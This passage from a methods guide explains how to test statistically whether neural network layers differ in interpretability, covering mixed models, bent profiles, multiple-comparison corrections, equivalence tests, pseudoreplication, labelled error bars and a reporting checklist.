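*The Role of Feature Interactions in Graph-based Tabular Deep Learning* (2025) used a mixed model because ten seeds shared each data split, so their results were not independent. A comparison of layers also needs a run-by-layer effect. A run effect alone accounts for some networks being more interpretable in every layer, but not for the gap between layers varying from network to network, so the model would still treat units from the same network as independent evidence about the gap.

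This model, fitted to the three run averages for each layer, gives t = 1.85 on four degrees of freedom and a p-value of about 0.14. It has two more degrees of freedom than the paired t-test because it assumes that the gaps between all pairs of layers vary equally across runs. This makes it somewhat more powerful, but the conclusion is the same. A mixed model is more useful when the number of scored units differs between runs, or when the researcher wants to include width.

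### Profiles that bend

A straight line is a poor summary if scores rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. Scores of 0.86, 0.82, 0.80, 0.82 and 0.86 at five evenly spaced layers give a fitted line with a slope of zero, although the scores differ. Krishnamachari advises plotting the residuals, the differences between the scores and the fitted line. If they form a U, the model probably needs a squared term.

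For three layers, the contrast for a bend is the middle score minus the average of the other two. In the invented table, its values for the three runs are −0.005, −0.020 and 0.030, with a mean of 0.002. The 95% interval runs from −0.06 to 0.07, so we can't tell from the table whether the profile bends either.

The published MIS curve for convolutional and linear layers turns twice. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel call the shape "almost sinusoidal". A squared term allows only one turn, so the simplest polynomial that fits is a cubic:

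score = a + b · depth + c · depth² + d · depth³

This has four coefficients, so a researcher needs at least five layers, and preferably many more, to tell whether it fits. The choice of layers matters as much as their number, because layers at relative depths of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 would show only the rising part of the curve. To test whether a new network follows the published pattern, a researcher could choose three contrasts in advance: the changes in interpretability from depth 0 to 0.2, from 0.2 to 0.9 and from 0.9 to 1. The researcher would need to calculate each change separately for every run.

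Averaging the curves first can hide a bend whose position differs between runs. If one network peaks at a depth of 0.6 and another at 0.8, the average has a lower, broader peak. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) reports a similar result for a small language model. Copies trained from different seeds learned to distinguish the senses of ambiguous words in much the same way, but the layer with the most important components for the task varied markedly. Plotting each run as a separate line is therefore worthwhile.

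### Many layers and many scores

Testing many pairs of layers will almost certainly produce some false differences. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) simulated four equally good models that answered the same 400 questions. Testing each of the six pairs at the 5% level produced at least one false difference in 19% of simulations.

The Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests, cut the false alarm rate to 4%. A single overall test of whether any of the models differ had a rate of 5%. For the invented table, an overall test of the three layers gives a p-value of about 0.29.

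The 16 blocks of a ResNet-50 form 120 pairs, so the Bonferroni level for each pair is 0.05/120, or about 0.0004. With three runs, the mean gap between two blocks would have to be 28 times the standard deviation of that gap across runs to reach this level. Holm's method is less strict: it compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/120, the next with 0.05/119 and so on, and stops at the first that fails. But the smallest p-value still has to meet the Bonferroni level, so with few runs, testing a single contrast fixed in advance is far more useful than testing all the pairs.

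Each additional score is another test. A researcher who computes the MIS, the number of unique detectors and class selectivity, and then reports whichever shows a trend, has three chances of a false alarm. Researchers should instead name one main score in advance and report the others whatever the results.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Without correction for the number of tests, the analysis found parts of its brain that appeared to respond. The paper repeats the demonstration with BERT, a language model, using random weights. It correlates many directions in each layer with whether a film review is positive, and some correlations are significant at the 5% level although the network has learned nothing. A correction would remove these results,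 but other results look strong until the researcher compares them with a randomised network, so each layer still needs its own baseline.

### Showing that layers do not differ

A p-value of 0.19 does not show that the layers are equally interpretable. To support that claim, the researcher has to choose a margin in advance, which is the largest gap that would make no practical difference. For a lab that would study the late layer only if it were at least two points clearer, the margin is 0.02.

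In an equivalence test, the researcher assumes that the gap is at least as large as the margin and looks for evidence against this. They compute a 90% confidence interval for the gap and check whether all of it lies between −0.02 and 0.02. The 90% interval gives a test at the 5% level because the gap has to be significantly above −0.02 and significantly below 0.02, each in a one-sided test at 5%. Krishnamachari's version uses a stricter 95% interval.

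For the invented table, the 90% interval runs from −0.015 to 0.075, so the equivalence test fails. The researcher could claim equivalence only with a margin above 0.075, which is larger than most differences between layers in the published MIS data.

Knopov and Shvai derive a formula for the number of runs. Adapted to a gap between two layers of the same network, it is

S ≥ s² · (1.645 + 1.282)² / δ²

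where δ is the margin. The value 1.645 comes from the 5% level and 1.282 from a power of 80%. With s = 0.026 and δ = 0.02 this gives 15 runs, or 17 after allowing for the small sample. A margin of 0.01 takes about 62. Both figures assume that the true gap is exactly zero, and any real difference raises them.

Two or three runs are almost never enough. Knopov and Shvai compared versions of the small convolutional network trained with different optimisers, the algorithms that adjust the weights during training. With ten matched pairs of runs, the test confirmed that the two versions had accuracies within one percentage point of each other. The researchers then repeated the test on every possible set of three of those pairs, and only 3% of the sets led to the same conclusion.

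### Errors that make a trend look stronger

The most serious error is pseudoreplication, which here means treating units from the same network as if they were independent training runs. The invented study scored 1,500 units per layer over its three runs. If scores within a layer have a standard deviation of 0.13, a test on the pooled units gives the gap of 0.03 a standard error of 0.005. This makes the gap appear to be more than six standard errors from zero, with a p-value below one in a billion. The correct p-value for a claim about the training recipe is 0.19.

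*The Granularity Gap* (2026) measures the size of this error in an audit of Google's Gemini models. The 8,830 responses in its data came from only 350 prompts, and responses to the same prompt tended to be alike. The effective sample size is the number of responses divided by

1 + (m − 1) · ρ

where m is the number of responses per prompt and ρ is the share of the variance that lies between prompts. With m of about 25 and ρ = 0.171, the divisor is 5.15, so the responses are worth only about 1,716 independent ones and the published intervals are about 2.3 times too narrow.

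In the invented study, differences between runs account for only about 2% of the variance within a layer. But each run contributes 500 units, and with groups that large, even a small correlation between units in the same run greatly reduces the effective sample size. The divisor is about 10, so the 1,500 units carry about as much information as 150 independent ones.

Correlating averages instead of individual layers causes a different problem. In the 835-model study, the correlation of 0.85 between depth and MIS is over 30 bin averages, which hide most of the scatter between layers. If the trend is a straight line, r is the correlation over individual layers and each bin holds k layers, the correlation over bins is about

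r / √( r² + (1 − r²) / k )

With 100 layers per bin, a correlation of 0.16 over individual layers becomes 0.85 over bin averages. Depth explains about 2.5% of the variation between individual layers, but a reader might take 0.85 to mean that it explains 72%. Bin averages show the shape of a curve well, but a paper should also report the correlation over individual layers.

Related models are not independent either. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) studied about two million models on Hugging Face and found that descriptions of models from the same family tree are much more alike than those of random pairs. This is only indirect evidence about the models' internal features, but models that share a design or starting weights will probably share some quirks in those features. If the 835 models fell into 40 equal families, and family explained half of the variation in their depth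 trends, they would provide about as much information as 76 independent models.

*A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) warns that a correlation across language models could come entirely from differences between model families, so it also reports the correlation within each family. A study of layers could compute a depth trend for each network, average the trends within each family, and treat each family as one observation.

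Choosing which layers to compare after seeing the scores exaggerates the gap between them. Suppose all 16 blocks of a ResNet-50 are equally interpretable and each score has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.02. The highest score will then exceed the lowest by 0.07 on average. In the invented table, the late layer scores highest in run 1 and the middle layer in run 3, while run 2 has a tie for the highest score. A researcher with no basis for choosing layers in advance can choose them in one run and test the gap in the others.

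Error bars without a label are almost impossible to interpret. The late layer in the invented table has an average of 0.843, and a paper could print any of these after it:

| What the error bar shows | Size |
|---|---|
| Standard deviation between runs | ±0.015 |
| Standard error over runs | ±0.009 |
| 95% confidence interval over runs | ±0.038 |
| 95% confidence interval over 500 units of one network | ±0.011 |

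In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) state in the caption that their error bars show the standard deviation over three seeds, and that the automated interpretability score comes from a single run. Readers can therefore tell that the difference on that score, 0.90 for trained SAEs against 0.87 for partly random ones, has no estimate of seed noise. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel state that their error bars are 95% confidence intervals for the mean over units, so the bars don't show how much the units differ from one another.

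### Judging a table from a single run

Many published comparisons have only one run per network. Run 1 alone, with scores of 0.81, 0.83 and 0.86 from 500 units per layer, illustrates what a reader can conclude from a single run.

1. Identify the claim. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, accepts a single seed for a measurement whose error the researcher can estimate from within the run, but not for a difference between ways of training. A comparison of layers in one trained network can meet the first condition. A claim about the training recipe can't.
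2. Check the claim about that network. With a standard deviation of 0.13 between units, the gap of 0.05 has a standard error of 0.008, so it is about six standard errors from zero. If the authors chose the layers in advance, the late layer of this network very probably does score higher. Width, baselines or the bias of the score may still explain why.
3. Look for an outside estimate of how much the gap varies between runs. Suppose a similar network has a spread of 0.026. If that estimate came from three runs, a single gap would have to exceed 0.11. If it came from five, the threshold would be 0.07, and if the spread were known exactly it would be 0.052. The gap of 0.05 falls short each time.
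4. If there is no outside estimate, work backwards. A gap of 0.05 is significant for the recipe only if its standard deviation between runs is below 0.05/1.96, or about 0.026. A reader who thinks the gap could easily vary by more than that between seeds shouldn't accept the claim.

An outside estimate has to cover variation between training runs, so a threshold for reseed noise, such as Chanin's 0.016, is no substitute.

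A second run adds less than readers may expect, because a t-test on two runs gives a significant result only if the mean gap is about nine times its standard deviation. Disagreement between the two runs is still a useful warning. With three runs, readers can do the paired test from the published scores if the paper lists each run separately.

The most useful data to request from the authors are therefore the scores for every layer in every run, including any runs they left out. If they trained only one network, the next best are the scores for every unit, which at least allow a proper test for that network. Readers may also want to ask when the authors chose the layers and the main score, and how many other combinations they tried.

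Authors often can't retrain a large published model. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) acknowledges that most language models come without alternative seeds, but argues that generalisation across seeds is no less important for that. It suggests using the few model families that do provide them. For image networks, researchers could start with the 1,000 small networks that Knopov and Shvai analysed. Without training anything, they could score several layers in a few dozen of these networks and measure directly how much the gap varies. The networks are much smaller and less accurate than a ResNet-50, so the result would be only a rough guide.

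### What a comparison of layers should report

Krishnamachari gives a general list of minimum requirements for experiments in computer science, including a hypothesis that could turn out false, a defined unit of analysis, several independent runs and effect sizes with 95% intervals. For a comparison of layers, a minimum list would be:

- The claim, and whether it concerns one trained network, a training recipe or convolutional networks in general.
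- The main score, the layers and the contrast, and whether the researchers fixed them before seeing the results.
- The number of networks and SAEs trained, with the reason for leaving out any run.
- The score of each layer in each run, as well as the average.
- The type, relative depth and width of each layer, how many units were scored and how they were chosen.
- The gap or slope with a 95% interval that treats runs as the repetitions, or a clear statement that there was only one run.
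- The meaning of every error bar.
- A baseline for each layer, and the reseed noise of any automated judge.
- Every layer and score tested, and the correction used.
- For a claim that layers do not differ, the margin and the equivalence test.
- A file with the score of every unit, so that others can repeat the analysis.
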